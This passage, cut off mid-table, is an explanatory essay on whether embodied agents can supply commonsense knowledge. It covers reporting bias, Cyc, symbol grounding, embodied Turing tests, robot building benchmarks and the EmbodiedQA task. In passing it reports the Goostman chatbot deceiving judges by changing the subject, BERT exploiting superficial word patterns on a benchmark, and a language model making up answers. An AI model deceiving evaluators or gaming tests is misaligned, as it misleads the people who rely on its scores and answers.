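# Embodied question answering and interactive task learning as routes to commonsense knowledge

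## Why commonsense knowledge might need agents that perceive and act

Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge about objects, actions and people that speakers assume and seldom state, such as that a cut cucumber ends up in pieces. Computers that handle language need it, and since the 1980s AI researchers have tried to supply it by writing it out as rules, collecting it from volunteers and extracting it from text. In *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, a survey of tests and methods for machine language understanding, Storks, Gao and Chai (2019) proposed also studying commonsense knowledge in embodied agents. These are programs that use language and that sense and act from a position inside a simulated or physical world.

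They had two kinds of task in mind. In embodied question answering (EQA), an agent answers a question about a place by moving through it and looking around. In interactive task learning (ITL), an agent learns a new task from a teacher through instruction, demonstration, questions and practice. They also pointed to the physically embodied Turing test, Charles Ortiz's 2016 proposal to test language, perception, reasoning and action together in a physical task. The suggestion takes up five sentences near the end of a long survey, and most of the reasons for it are in the body of the survey or in older work on text and meaning.

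### What a reader has to supply

The survey opens with a very short story by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Jack needs money, so he shakes his piggy bank, and he is disappointed when it makes no sound. Any adult reader concludes that Jack found no money, though the story doesn't say so. The reader draws roughly on the knowledge that piggy banks hold coins, that coins are money, that coins are made of metal, which is hard, and that hard things rattle when shaken in a container, so a silent bank is empty. The reader also knows that people feel bad when they fail to get something they need, and may guess that Jack is a child, since most piggy banks belong to children.

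Storks and colleagues distinguish commonsense knowledge from two other kinds of knowledge a reader has. Linguistic knowledge covers word meanings, grammar and the structure of discourse, and it lets a reader work out who shook what. They use "common knowledge" for encyclopedic facts, which people state, often explicitly, such as the fact that canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals. People leave commonsense knowledge unstated because nearly everyone has it.

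The border between commonsense and encyclopedic knowledge is not sharp, and many of the databases that the survey lists under commonsense contain both. Storks and colleagues think people generally learn commonsense knowledge from their own experience. But they allow that one can also infer some of it by generalizing over facts that people do state, so a system might be able to learn some of it from text.

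Researchers in this area focus especially on intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. When somebody drops a glass of water, an onlooker uses intuitive physics to predict shards and a slippery floor, and intuitive psychology to infer that the drop was an accident and that the person is now embarrassed or annoyed. Infants show some of both before they can talk, which is one reason to suspect that people do not first get this knowledge from language.

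### Reporting bias

If people leave out what everyone knows, counting what they do write gives a distorted picture of the world. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Phrases like "my eyes" or "her eyes" outnumbered the same phrases with "spleen" by about 390 to one, although nearly everybody has both.

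Their most telling comparison is between crashes in the United States in 2006 and mentions of such crashes on the web. The last column here is the third divided by the second.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

A program that judged how often events happen by how often text mentions them would conclude that planes crash about twice as often as motorcycles, but there were over a thousand motorcycle crashes for every plane crash. The web pages also cover other countries and years, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful.

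Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to two habits of speakers. People omit what the listener already knows, following the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxim to be as informative as necessary and no more. They also prefer to talk about what is interesting. As a result, they are more likely to mention that a man has one leg than that he has two.

The counts show that text distorts how often things occur, but 47,000 mentions of spleens are still plenty for learning that people have spleens. More important for embodied agents is Gordon and Van Durme's hypothesis that some basic knowledge is never stated in text, because it is innate or because children learn it before language, through physical interaction with the world. They support this hypothesis only with examples, such as that nobody can grab a thing that is out of reach and that a solid object is not in two places at once.

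The same paper also contains a good objection to relying on this too heavily, because knowledge that nobody states can still leave traces in text. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "I dropped a glass but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme describe ways of extracting such implied knowledge, and they leave open whether reporting bias limits what a machine can learn by reading.

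### Writing it all down

Researchers who distrust text can write the knowledge out themselves. The largest attempt is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and which Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, ranks as the most important project of its kind. Its engineers encode everyday knowledge by hand in a formal logic. Its builders put the goal at around 100 million axioms in *Cyc*, a progress report after the first five years. By 2019 the version for researchers held over 7 million assertions, though the units and versions may differ, so the numbers are only loosely comparable. The work is slow and expensive. Storks and colleagues cite an estimate that a hand-written Cyc statement costs $5.71, while one that software extracts from Wikipedia costs less than two cents.

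Gaps in such a database also produce errors. Gordon and Van Durme quote Lenat's recollection that Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database included only famous people from those times.

ConceptNet took a cheaper approach, growing out of a project that collected plain-English statements from volunteers online. It stores them as a network in which labelled links join words and phrases. Version 5.5 had more than 21 million links, but the paper introducing Event2Mind, a test about people's likely intentions and reactions, found that ConceptNet still lacked many of the relations the test required. OpenBookQA is a set of questions that call for outside knowledge. Adding facts from ConceptNet to a neural network (a program that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings to fit examples) made its answers to these questions worse, apparently because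 the extra facts were a distraction. None of the systems in the 2019 survey used Cyc.

Someone writing down what everybody knows has no good way to notice what is still missing. Davis and Marcus (2015) illustrate the problem with questions such as whether a polyester shirt would work as a salad ingredient, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Probably no one would think to enter the answers in a database until a machine had got them wrong.

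### Two meanings of "grounding"

Missing facts are one trouble. Another concerns the words in which anyone would write the facts down.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could have meaning of their own, not just the meaning people read into them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more Chinese characters, never to the things they refer to. He proposed connecting a base set of words to the senses. For example, a system would learn to recognize horses by sight, and the word "horse" would be connected to that ability.

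Words defined using these can then inherit their meaning. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023) repeats Harnad's example of someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and so could identify a zebra on first seeing one from the description "horse with stripes". So even on Harnad's view, a learner needs contact with the world for only some words and can learn the rest by reading. Harnad aimed the problem at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes. Later writers, including Suglia and colleagues, extend it to neural networks that learn from text alone.

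Joyce Chai, the last author of the 2019 survey, works on robots, for which this is a practical problem. In *Language to Action* (2018), Chai, Gao and colleagues use the term "semantic grounding" for linking words to an agent's own perceptions and actions. A robot that hears "cut the cucumber" has to find both the cucumber and the knife in its camera image, even though the command doesn't mention a knife. Chai's group had found that people almost never name the instrument when they use a set of everyday verbs. The robot then has to turn "cut" into movements its arm can make, and some industrial arms can only open the gripper, close it, or move to a position.

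Chai and colleagues distinguish this from communicative grounding, the process by which two partners in a conversation reach shared knowledge and assumptions. The idea comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) analyze a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", and Alan says "yeah" before she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had uttered the question but not yet succeeded in asking it, because Barbara had not understood him. Partners keep checking until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose, a standard Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

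A robot might link "cup" to every cup in view and still bring a dirty one, because the speaker took for granted that nobody wants to drink from a dirty cup. Chai and colleagues argue that people leave such commonsense knowledge unsaid because they assume their partner shares it, but the robot does not. They propose giving the robot ways to acquire this knowledge, and their own work on teaching robots focuses on the changes in the world that verbs such as "open" and "slice" describe.

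### The argument of 2019

The steps below are a fair reconstruction of the argument by Storks and colleagues, who did not number their steps and left the third implicit.

1. People leave much commonsense knowledge unstated, because they take it for granted.
2. Text and knowledge bases therefore lack much of it. Researchers cannot easily list what is missing either, since it is just as obvious to them.
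3. An agent that has to act on language fails visibly where the knowledge is missing.
4. So researchers who work with such agents can find out what commonsense knowledge language use requires, and they can tackle the acquisition of knowledge and the interpretation of language as one problem.

They suggested only that it may be worth exploring. Four years later, Suglia and colleagues went further. They reviewed 50 datasets and 51 models that combine language with vision, and called physical embodiment essential for understanding situations and events. That claim seems stronger than a literature review can support. A review can show which abilities existing tasks exercise, but testing whether a system without a body would fail requires building one and comparing it with an embodied system.

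Step 1 is hard to dispute. Step 2 is the weakest, because it concludes that text lacks commonsense knowledge from the fact that people seldom state it. The sentences about legs and dropped glasses show how much of that knowledge text can still convey. Storks and colleagues wrote only that models trained on web text were likely to lack commonsense knowledge, and language models have since done well on many written commonsense tests.

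High scores on written tests were, however, part of what made step 3 attractive. By October 2019 the best systems had passed the human score on several of the survey's benchmarks, but there was evidence that some had done so without the reasoning the tests were meant to measure. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, exploited superficial word patterns on a test of argument comprehension. In another test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program must decide, for instance, what "it" refers to in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, concedes that this test did not require the commonsense reasoning its designers had expected it to. A kitchen task seems harder to complete without such reasoning, since an agent that makes a wrong assumption about milk can spill it.

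But it can be hard to tell why an agent failed. An agent that comes back without the milk may not know that milk belongs in the fridge, or it may have failed to recognize the fridge or got stuck in a doorway. Simulated worlds raise another difficulty, which Storks and colleagues do not discuss. Programmers decide in advance what each action does, so if slicing an apple yields slices, someone has already written down that piece of commonsense knowledge. Nobody has to specify these effects in a physical kitchen. In either kind of kitchen, an agent working alone will encounter a lot of intuitive physics but very little of the psychology that explains Jack's disappointment.

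### The diagnostic claim and the acquisition claim

Step 4 combines two claims. The diagnostic claim is that researchers learn what commonsense knowledge is needed by watching agents fail at practical tasks. The acquisition claim is that agents can acquire commonsense knowledge and learn to interpret language together, through practical interaction. Either could be true without the other. An agent that learned nothing would still support the diagnostic claim if researchers learned from its failures what knowledge it needed. A neural network might learn a great deal about kitchens but store it in numerical parameters that nobody can interpret, leaving researchers no closer to knowing what that knowledge is.

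Researchers would have good evidence for the diagnostic claim if they traced an agent's failure to a specific piece of missing knowledge, preferably one they had not thought of before, and fixed the failure by supplying that knowledge. The claim would be weakened if most failures came from errors in perception or navigation, or if agents did well without the knowledge. For example, a system that never sees the house might answer questions about it by guessing, nearly as well as one that does see it.

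To show that an agent acquires commonsense knowledge through interaction, one would want it, after interacting, to handle an object or room it has not encountered before and to understand some sentence better as a result. It should also outperform a similar system that had the same text but no interaction. If both do equally well, the interaction was not the source of the knowledge. Knowledge that the designers entered by hand does not count as acquired, even if it is useful.

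### How such agents learn

Judging either claim requires some idea of how the agent was trained. In imitation learning, which roboticists also call learning from demonstration, the agent gets examples of what a person (or a program that already has the solution) did in each situation, and it learns to do the same. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they go well. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Chai's group, for instance, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to decide when to ask its teacher a question and which question to ask.

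Trial and error takes many attempts, and a real robot can do serious damage long before it has made enough of them, so much of this training happens in simulators. A simulator is a program that computes what an agent would see from its position and what its actions would change, for example in a virtual house. Many recent agents also build on a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from images and text, takes both as input and answers in text. These agents start with whatever the model learned from its training data. If such an agent goes straight to the fridge when someone asks for milk, that knowledge may well have come from captions and recipes the model was trained on before the agent took any actions.

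## The physically embodied Turing test

In *Why We Need a Physically Embodied Turing Test* (2016), an article for *AI Magazine*, Charles Ortiz suggests testing machines by having them build things. He wrote it while he headed an artificial intelligence laboratory at Nuance, a speech-recognition company. Most of that issue of the magazine was about what should replace the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge chats by text and the machine passes if the judge takes it for a human.

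### What a typed conversation leaves out

One reason for wanting to replace the Turing test was the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which fooled about a third of the judges in five-minute chats at a University of Reading event in June 2014. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa and relied mostly on changing the subject. *Am I Human?* (Marcus, 2017) reprints an exchange in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has. The program said between two and four, suggested three, and asked what Aaronson's specialty was. The special issue's editorial, *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016), calls Turing's test "highly gameable" and describes it as an exercise in deception.

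A patient judge would have caught Goostman, so this is an argument against short interviews more than against conversation. The editorial summarizes a different complaint from Ortiz, who wanted tests that cover language, perception, reasoning and action. A typed conversation exercises only language and reasoning, so a machine could answer every question honestly and well and still be unable to find the right screw in a bag of parts. Brooks points out in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing himself separated embodied from disembodied intelligence in a 1948 paper, two years before he described the test.

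Ortiz's complaint holds up better today than the one about deception, since large language models don't need to dodge questions about camels. In *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, a group of roboticists at Brown University accepts that these models have passed Turing's test by many measures, but argues that something is still missing.

Robert French had argued in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) that a physical version is unnecessary. He held that the typed test already requires a human-like body and a human life, because a judge can ask about things that people know only from having them. That may be right about what a conversation could reveal in principle, but the judge still has to think of the questions. Many of the useful questions about commonsense knowledge don't occur to anyone, as Davis and Marcus's polyester salad suggests. A physical test can expose a gap that nobody thought to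 ask about, for example when a badly stacked wall falls over.

### The construction challenge

An early version of Ortiz's idea stayed close to Turing's original test. As You (2015) describes it in a *Science* report on a workshop about new tests, a machine and a human each operate a robotic arm, for example to play with a toy, while holding a conversation about what they are doing. A judge rates how human the computer's performance is. Giving both players the same kind of arm seems sensible, because it keeps the judge from identifying the machine by its hardware.

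By 2017 the test involved little imitation. In a sidebar to Marcus's article, the journalist John Pavlus describes a test with two tracks. In the construction track, a robot builds a structure from parts by following spoken, written and illustrated instructions, much like a person assembling flat-pack furniture. In the exploration track, the robot gets toy blocks and a series of open-ended requests that require increasing creativity, such as "build a wall", "build a house" and "attach a garage to the house". Each track ends with a communication challenge, in which the robot must explain what it did. Robots could take the test alone, in groups or with people.

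Nautilus, a science magazine, described a cooperative version under the joking title "The IKEA Challenge". The robot reads the written instructions, chooses the right piece and holds it in position while a human teammate turns the screw. This requires some intuitive psychology that an agent working alone would not need, because the robot has to leave room for the teammate's screwdriver and notice when the teammate is ready for the next piece.

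The tracks also need different scoring. A judge can compare a finished chair with the picture in the leaflet, but "build a house" comes with no picture, so the judge has to use their own common sense to decide what counts as a house. The exploration track is more interesting for the 2019 argument about unstated knowledge, because a request like "attach a garage to the house" leaves out nearly everything that a furniture leaflet is meant to spell out.

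### "Attach a garage to the house"

Suppose a robot hears this request just after building a small house out of toy blocks on a table. It first has to work out that "the house" means the blocks in front of it. It should also leave the house standing, even though nobody told it to. A robot that took blocks from the house to make the garage would have got the request wrong.

A garage has to let a car in, so one side needs an opening at ground level, wide enough for a car and facing away from the house. The garage also has to be scaled to this house rather than to a real car. Loose blocks don't fasten to each other, so "attach" has to mean pushing the garage up against a wall. Putting it on the roof would also attach it, in a sense, but cars can't drive up there.

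The opening needs a block across the top, and that block must be supported at both ends. So the robot has to build the sides first and hold the top block until it rests on both of them.

Only that last part is intuitive physics. Most of the rest is knowledge of how people use buildings and what the speaker would object to, and a builder could still stack blocks without it.

Suppose the robot makes a neat closed box. It may not know that cars have to get into garages, or it may know this and have given up on the top block after dropping it three times. The communication challenge could help distinguish these cases, because a robot that mentions the dropped block has a different problem from one that considers the box finished. But the explanation is useful only if it gives the real cause, and a language model can produce a sensible reason for almost anything. A tester would learn more by changing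 one thing at a time. If the robot adds a doorway after hearing "the car has to get in", it lacked the knowledge, or at least failed to use it. If it adds one only after getting a longer, lighter block, the trouble was in its grip or planning.

### Harnad's Total Turing Test

Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem, had already proposed a test that requires much more than building with blocks. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* starts from the old philosophical puzzle of how anyone can know that other people have minds. In practice, Harnad says, we judge by what they can do. His Total Turing Test therefore requires a machine to do everything real people can do with objects and other people, both verbally and physically, in a way that people cannot distinguish from how a real person does it.

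Harnad added the body in response to an argument by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese could give good written answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them. This suggests that a machine could also pass the typed test without understanding. Harnad considers the total test immune to this argument because seeing a cup and picking it up involve more than manipulating symbols.

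Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* later arranged such tests in a hierarchy. The lowest level, t1, covers "toy" fragments of human ability. T2 is the full typed test, T3 adds everything a person does with senses and limbs, and T4 also requires the machine's inner workings to match a person's. Ortiz's test is a fragment of T3. Harnad asks for a machine that could pass for an ordinary person even to someone who knew it for a lifetime, and an afternoon of building covers a tiny part of that. The machine need not have every human sense. *Language Writ Large* (2024), which contains a long conversation between Harnad and GPT-4, discusses Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned language through touch.

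The two proposals also have different purposes. Harnad wanted to know when we would have no grounds for denying that a machine has a mind. Ortiz wanted a contest that would push research forward, and a contest that takes a lifetime would be useless for that. *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant* suggests making an embodied test manageable by having the machine imitate something easier than an able-bodied adult expert, such as a toddler or an animal.

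### Artificial beavers

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and a large group of other neuroscientists and AI researchers propose an "embodied Turing test" for artificial animals, which may be robots or simulations. An artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The researchers want to begin with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, using the detailed recordings of behaviour and brain activity that neuroscientists already have.

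Zador and colleagues' test has nearly the same name as Ortiz's and also includes a construction task, in which an artificial beaver builds a dam. They leave language out on purpose, so nobody tells the beaver what to build, and it can't explain the dam afterwards. They argue that abstract thought is a recent addition to sensorimotor abilities that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and that getting from an artificial animal to human-level intelligence would be a considerably smaller step than building the animal. An artificial beaver could show what a builder must know about branches, mud and running water, but without language it couldn't show what speakers leave unsaid.

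The ordering that Zador and colleagues propose is a conjecture, and AI has so far progressed in the opposite order. By 2022, language models could hold conversations that the researchers call surprisingly cogent, but no AI system was close to passing for an animal.

### Guessing who is at the controls

Other researchers kept Turing's original question but put a robot in front of the judge. In *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test*, people watched AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, and had to tell whether a person or a program was controlling it. The researchers ran three versions of the test and found that participants were guessing. They attributed this to people having too little experience with robots to judge their behaviour. If they are right, the result is weak evidence of the program's ability.

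Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, ran a similar test with a two-armed robot that could talk. They recruited 34 people in Barcelona. A hidden person operated the robot for half of them, and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, operated it for the other half. Each participant had four interactions with the robot. In two, they asked it for information about a university building, and in the other two, they decided whether to hand it a package. The robot stayed in place for one interaction of each pair and drove around for the other. After every interaction, participants said whether they thought the operator was a human or an AI.

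The language model had to wait roughly 0.3 seconds per character before replying, to imitate a person typing. The human operators typed too, and the robot spoke both the model's and the operators' words in the same synthetic voice.

Participants were right 71 times out of 136, or 52 percent, which is no better than chance.

| Actual operator | Answered "human" | Answered "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 18 | 50 |
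| Language model | 15 | 53 |

People answered "AI" about three times in four whoever was operating the robot, so their high accuracy on the language model was roughly offset by their low accuracy on the humans. Hriscu and colleagues suggest that the human operators sounded stiff because they had guidelines to follow, and by their measure the humans were even more formal than the model. Made-up answers don't seem to have made the model easier to identify, although Hriscu and colleagues conclude that they did. Participants identified the model in six of the eight cases where it made up an answer (75 percent) and in 53 of 68 cases overall (78 percent).

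Each participant dealt with the same operator four times, so the 136 answers are statistically closer to 34 independent opinions.

For commonsense knowledge, the larger problem is that both operators used the same software for movement. Whether the person pressed a button or the model sent a signal, the robot approached or stretched out its arm in the same way. The operators differed only in their wording and in when they triggered a movement. The test was therefore essentially conversational, and a judge could not have learned from it whether the language model knew how to handle a package. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) instead proposes a Turing test for robots in which only nonverbal behaviour counts. Ortiz's later version avoids the issue because whether a chair stands up or falls over does not depend on who a judge thinks built it.

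### Robots and programs that build

In 2017 Pavlus rated the difficulty of Ortiz's test as "science-fictional". The Winograd Schema Challenge, another of the workshop's ideas, took place in 2016, and the best of four programs scored 58 percent. The construction challenge seems to have remained a proposal, but parts of it have come about separately.

In 2018, two robot arms at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore assembled an IKEA chair, the Stefan, which has eight pages of instructions. According to *Nanyang Roboticists Teach Robots to Assemble IKEA Chair*, the team wanted to see a robot do a job designed only for people, with no special accommodations. The arms used cameras to find the parts and fitted pins by sliding them over the surface until a change in force indicated a hole. Fudzilla's *AI robot does something a human can't* reports that the assembly took a little over 20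 minutes and notes that there was no mention of the robots reading the instructions.

In 2021, the Furniture Assembly AI-Robot Challenge also required robots to recognize and interpret the assembly instructions before building a chair. The winning team, which described the contest in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2023), used neural networks to read the instructions and another program to turn them into a tree showing which part connects to which. A human operator fixed anything that went wrong, and teams lost points according to how often and for how long the operator intervened. They also lost points for taking longer than 45 minutes. Each team built the chair twice, first from the original instructions and then from modified ones. The winners report that they completed both builds with the fewest interventions of the four teams.

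Other researchers moved the conversation between partners into a virtual world. *IDAT* (2024) describes contests held in 2021 and 2022 in which an "architect" tells a "builder" program by chat what to make out of blocks. The builder should ask when an instruction is unclear. Spatial reasoning and a shortage of training data have been key bottlenecks for programs in this role. Neither is quite the gap in everyday knowledge that Storks and colleagues hoped to find.

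*BuildArena* (2025) has language models design and assemble three-dimensional structures from natural-language instructions in a simulated world with physical constraints, so a design that sounds plausible can still fail when built. The task doesn't require manual dexterity, so clumsiness can't explain a failure. But the models may have already learned from text everything they need to succeed.

*BuilderBench* (2025) is closer to a test of learning. Agents control a simulated robot and first explore a world of building blocks without instructions or rewards. They then have to build structures they have never seen before, which requires some physics, some mathematics and long sequences of steps. Many of the tasks were too hard for existing learning algorithms, so the benchmark also has an easier "training wheels" setting, in which an agent practises building the one structure it will be tested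 on.

*BuilderBench*'s makers later tested agents based on language models and opened a public leaderboard. Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents using GPT-5.2, a Claude Opus model and Gemini 3 Flash solved some simple tasks and failed the hard ones. They got some of the blocks into place, but they usually didn't form new hypotheses or try different strategies to find out more. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the result describes early 2026. It still bears on the acquisition claim, because these models knew a great deal about blocks from text and mostly failed to add to it by experimenting. However, *BuilderBench* has no sentences about garages to interpret, so an agent could master it without understanding any word better than before.

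Robots have progressed fastest on household chores. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of increasingly difficult tasks. They include opening a door with a round knob and, at the silver-medal level, frying an egg sunny side up and putting it on a plate. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

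### Does building test understanding or dexterity?

Holson's tasks were solved quickly, but a team that knows the task in advance can train a robot for that particular door or egg, so the robot need not work out what anybody wants. The robotics company Generalist gives an even clearer example in *The Robots Build Now, Too*, an account of its own system. A person builds a small Lego structure, and the robot looks at it and builds a copy. This takes sub-millimetre precision and pressing at just the right moment. But the person has already decided what to build and how the parts fit, and the robot gets no instruction in words. A robot can therefore be very good at building without ever needing to know what a garage is for, while a clumsy robot that does know might still fail.

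Ortiz can fairly reply that he never meant to isolate understanding. In Pavlus's account, the test appeals partly because it would bring together perception, action, cognition and language, which researchers tend to pursue separately. If action is part of intelligence, dexterity should count towards the score. This is a good defence of the test as a goal for AI as a whole, but a weaker defence of the diagnostic claim, because diagnosis requires knowing why the robot failed.

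The second mission of the 2021 furniture contest suggests a better answer. The chair's parts and the robot's hands stay much the same while the instructions change, which exposes a robot that has only memorized the assembly. A test could go further by borrowing from the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose questions come in pairs that differ by a single word but have different right answers. A robot that has built a house could be asked to "attach a garage" on one occasion and "attach a kennel" on another, with the same blocks. The stacking is about equally hard in both cases, so if the robot builds both the same size, with the same doorway, poor manipulation doesn't explain the failure.

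Another drawback is that the test is, in Pavlus's words, "cumbersome, tedious and difficult to automate". Someone has to scatter the parts, watch the robot and tidy up, and no two runs start exactly the same way. These problems matter for a contest. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, wanted prizes to go only to systems that other researchers could obtain and replicate. In You's report, he also warned against setting goals too far beyond present abilities, which he compared to offering a prize for space flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day.

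Virtual reality is the obvious remedy, but Ortiz had doubts about it. He told Pavlus that a real object might slip when the robot picks it up, or there might be a breeze, and that a virtual world can't easily reproduce all of that. But a simulator with general laws of motion avoids a problem with simulated kitchens, where programmers enter the effect of each action by hand. By dropping blocks in such a simulator, an agent can learn that a doorway needs something solid on both sides to hold up the top, a fact the programmers did not enter when they wrote down gravity and friction.

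Ortiz was more confident that nobody could cheat. He told Pavlus that he couldn't see how, unless someone put instructions on the internet for building everything that has ever been built. Nobody has published instructions that complete, but language models have since trained on an enormous number of assembly guides, floor plans and forum posts about garages. A robot that runs on one may therefore not need to be told about the car, though it would still have to place the top block so that it stays up.

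## EmbodiedQA: answering questions by moving through a simulated house

Embodied question answering doesn't require an agent to handle objects skillfully, as Ortiz's test does, so a clumsy agent can still show what it knows. Das, Datta and colleagues proposed the task, which they call EmbodiedQA, in *Embodied Question Answering*, a paper for the 2018 computer vision conference CVPR. Storks and colleagues recommended this kind of task a year later. The original EmbodiedQA agents are now outdated, since later ones build on vision-language models, but EmbodiedQA remains a good example of how hard it can be to tell what a score measures.

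### "What color is the car?"

In the paper's main example, an agent starts at a random spot in a house it has never seen and receives the question "What color is the car?" It has no map and can see only what is in view from its own position, which doesn't include a car. A person would guess that the car is in a garage on the outside of the house and would look for a door leading out. The agent should reason the same way, then leave the room, head outside, find the garage, turn until it can see the car, stop and answer "orange".

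The question doesn't mention a garage, so the agent has to supply that commonsense knowledge itself. Das and colleagues list common sense among the things it must learn.

Programs that answer questions about photographs often fail to connect a word to the right part of the picture, and fall back on whichever answer was common in training. Das and colleagues wanted their agent to ground a question in a sequence of actions instead. On this view, "garage" means, for the agent, to move towards the outside of the house, where people usually park the car. The sequence can't be fixed, because the garage's position varies from house to house. Anyone can check for this kind of understanding by watching whether the agent sets off in a different direction when the question is about a piano, as it should.

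The car is only an illustration. It is not among the 50 objects that the paper's questions can be about, which include a fish tank, a chessboard and a PlayStation.

### The houses and the questions

The houses come from House3D, a simulator that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe in *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment*. They built it from 45,622 houses that people had designed with an online interior-design tool. Every room and object has a label. An agent can move through doorways but not through walls or furniture, and it can't pick anything up. Das and colleagues used 767 of these houses, keeping only those that all three reviewers had judged realistic and that had at least a kitchen, a living room, a dining room and a bedroom.

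House3D partly avoids the problem of programmers writing in the commonsense knowledge themselves. The people who designed its houses put refrigerators in kitchens, without any programmer entering a rule that they belong there. So an agent could in principle learn something true about homes by moving through these houses, although it couldn't learn what happens to a dropped glass.

Small programs generate the questions. To produce "What room is the piano located in?", a program runs three operations on a house:

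1. *Select* lists all the objects in the house.
2. *Unique* keeps only those that occur once. If there are two air conditioners, it discards both, since a question about "the air conditioner" would be ambiguous.
3. *Query* puts each remaining object into the sentence, and the labels in the house supply the answer.

Das and colleagues designed nine question templates, some of which require counting or comparing distances. The first version of their dataset, EQA v1, uses four, which ask which room an object is in, what colour it is, what colour the object in a given room is, and what is on, above, below or next to an object. Each question has a single target object, so a program can compute the shortest path to the target and give the agent that path to imitate.

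### The entropy filter

An agent could answer "What room is the refrigerator located in?" without moving, because the answer is nearly always the kitchen. To remove such questions, Das and colleagues measured how evenly each question's answers were spread across all the houses. They used normalized entropy, which is the sum of *p* × log(1/*p*) over all possible answers, divided by the highest sum possible with that number of answers. Here *p* is the fraction of houses in which an answer is correct. The score is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if all answers are equally common. They dropped every question that scored below 0.5 or applied to fewer than four houses.

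Suppose every sofa is either brown or grey. If 90 percent are brown, the normalized entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47, and the filter drops the question. If 80 percent are brown, the entropy is about 0.72 and the filter keeps the question. A system that always answers "brown" without looking will then be right 80 percent of the time. With two possible answers, the filter keeps a question until the more common answer reaches about 89 percent.

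So the filter was too weak to prevent guessing. Its effect was also odd for anyone interested in common sense, because it was meant to remove the questions that are easiest to answer with common sense. Knowing that refrigerators are in kitchens could still help an agent find one and report its colour, but the agent would no longer be asked which room the refrigerator was in.

### How the agent works

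The agent consists of several neural networks. One of them, an image encoder, turns each camera picture into a short list of numbers. Das and colleagues trained the encoder beforehand to use that list to reconstruct the picture, identify the type of object each pixel belongs to, and estimate each pixel's distance from the camera. The agent therefore learned to recognize objects such as sofas from labelled pictures, before it began moving through houses.

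A question encoder reads the question word by word and produces another list of numbers. The agent has two question encoders, one for navigating and one for answering. In "What color is the chair in the kitchen?", the agent uses the word "kitchen" to find its way and needs "color" only once it arrives.

The navigator has two parts, a planner and a controller. The planner receives the current picture, the question, its last action and a memory of the trip so far, and chooses whether to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. A step forward covers at most 25 centimetres and a turn 9 degrees, so crossing a five-metre room takes at least 20 steps. So that the planner doesn't have to choose every step, the controller processes the new picture after each one and either repeats the action or returns control to the planner. It must return control after at most five repetitions. Because the planner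 makes fewer decisions per trip, it can more easily learn which ones mattered.

When the planner stops, or after 100 actions, the answering module compares the last five pictures with the question. It gives more weight to the pictures that match the question better and assigns a probability to each of 172 possible answers.

Training began with imitation. The navigator learned to predict the next action on the shortest path to the target, starting 10 steps away and moving 10 steps further back each round. The answering module learned separately, using the last five images of each path.

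An agent trained only on perfect paths has never had to recover from a wrong turn. Das and colleagues therefore froze the answering module and trained the navigator further with reinforcement learning, using two rewards. The agent received 5 points if it stopped and gave the right answer. For each step forward, it also received 0.005 times the reduction in its distance to the target.

The second reward is there because the first gives the agent so little information. Das and colleagues give the example of "How many rooms contain chairs?", which may take hundreds of actions to answer. If the agent learns only that its answer was wrong, it can't tell whether it misunderstood the question, failed to recognize a chair, took a wrong turn or miscounted. A researcher watching the agent has much the same difficulty, which is a problem for the diagnostic claim.

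### How close the agent came

Das and colleagues tested the agent in houses it had not trained in, starting it 10, 30 or 50 steps from the target. They measured its final distance from the target and the average rank it gave the correct answer among all 172 answers, where 1 is a perfect score. The three numbers in each table cell are for the three starting distances.

| Navigator | Final distance to target (metres) | Mean rank of correct answer |
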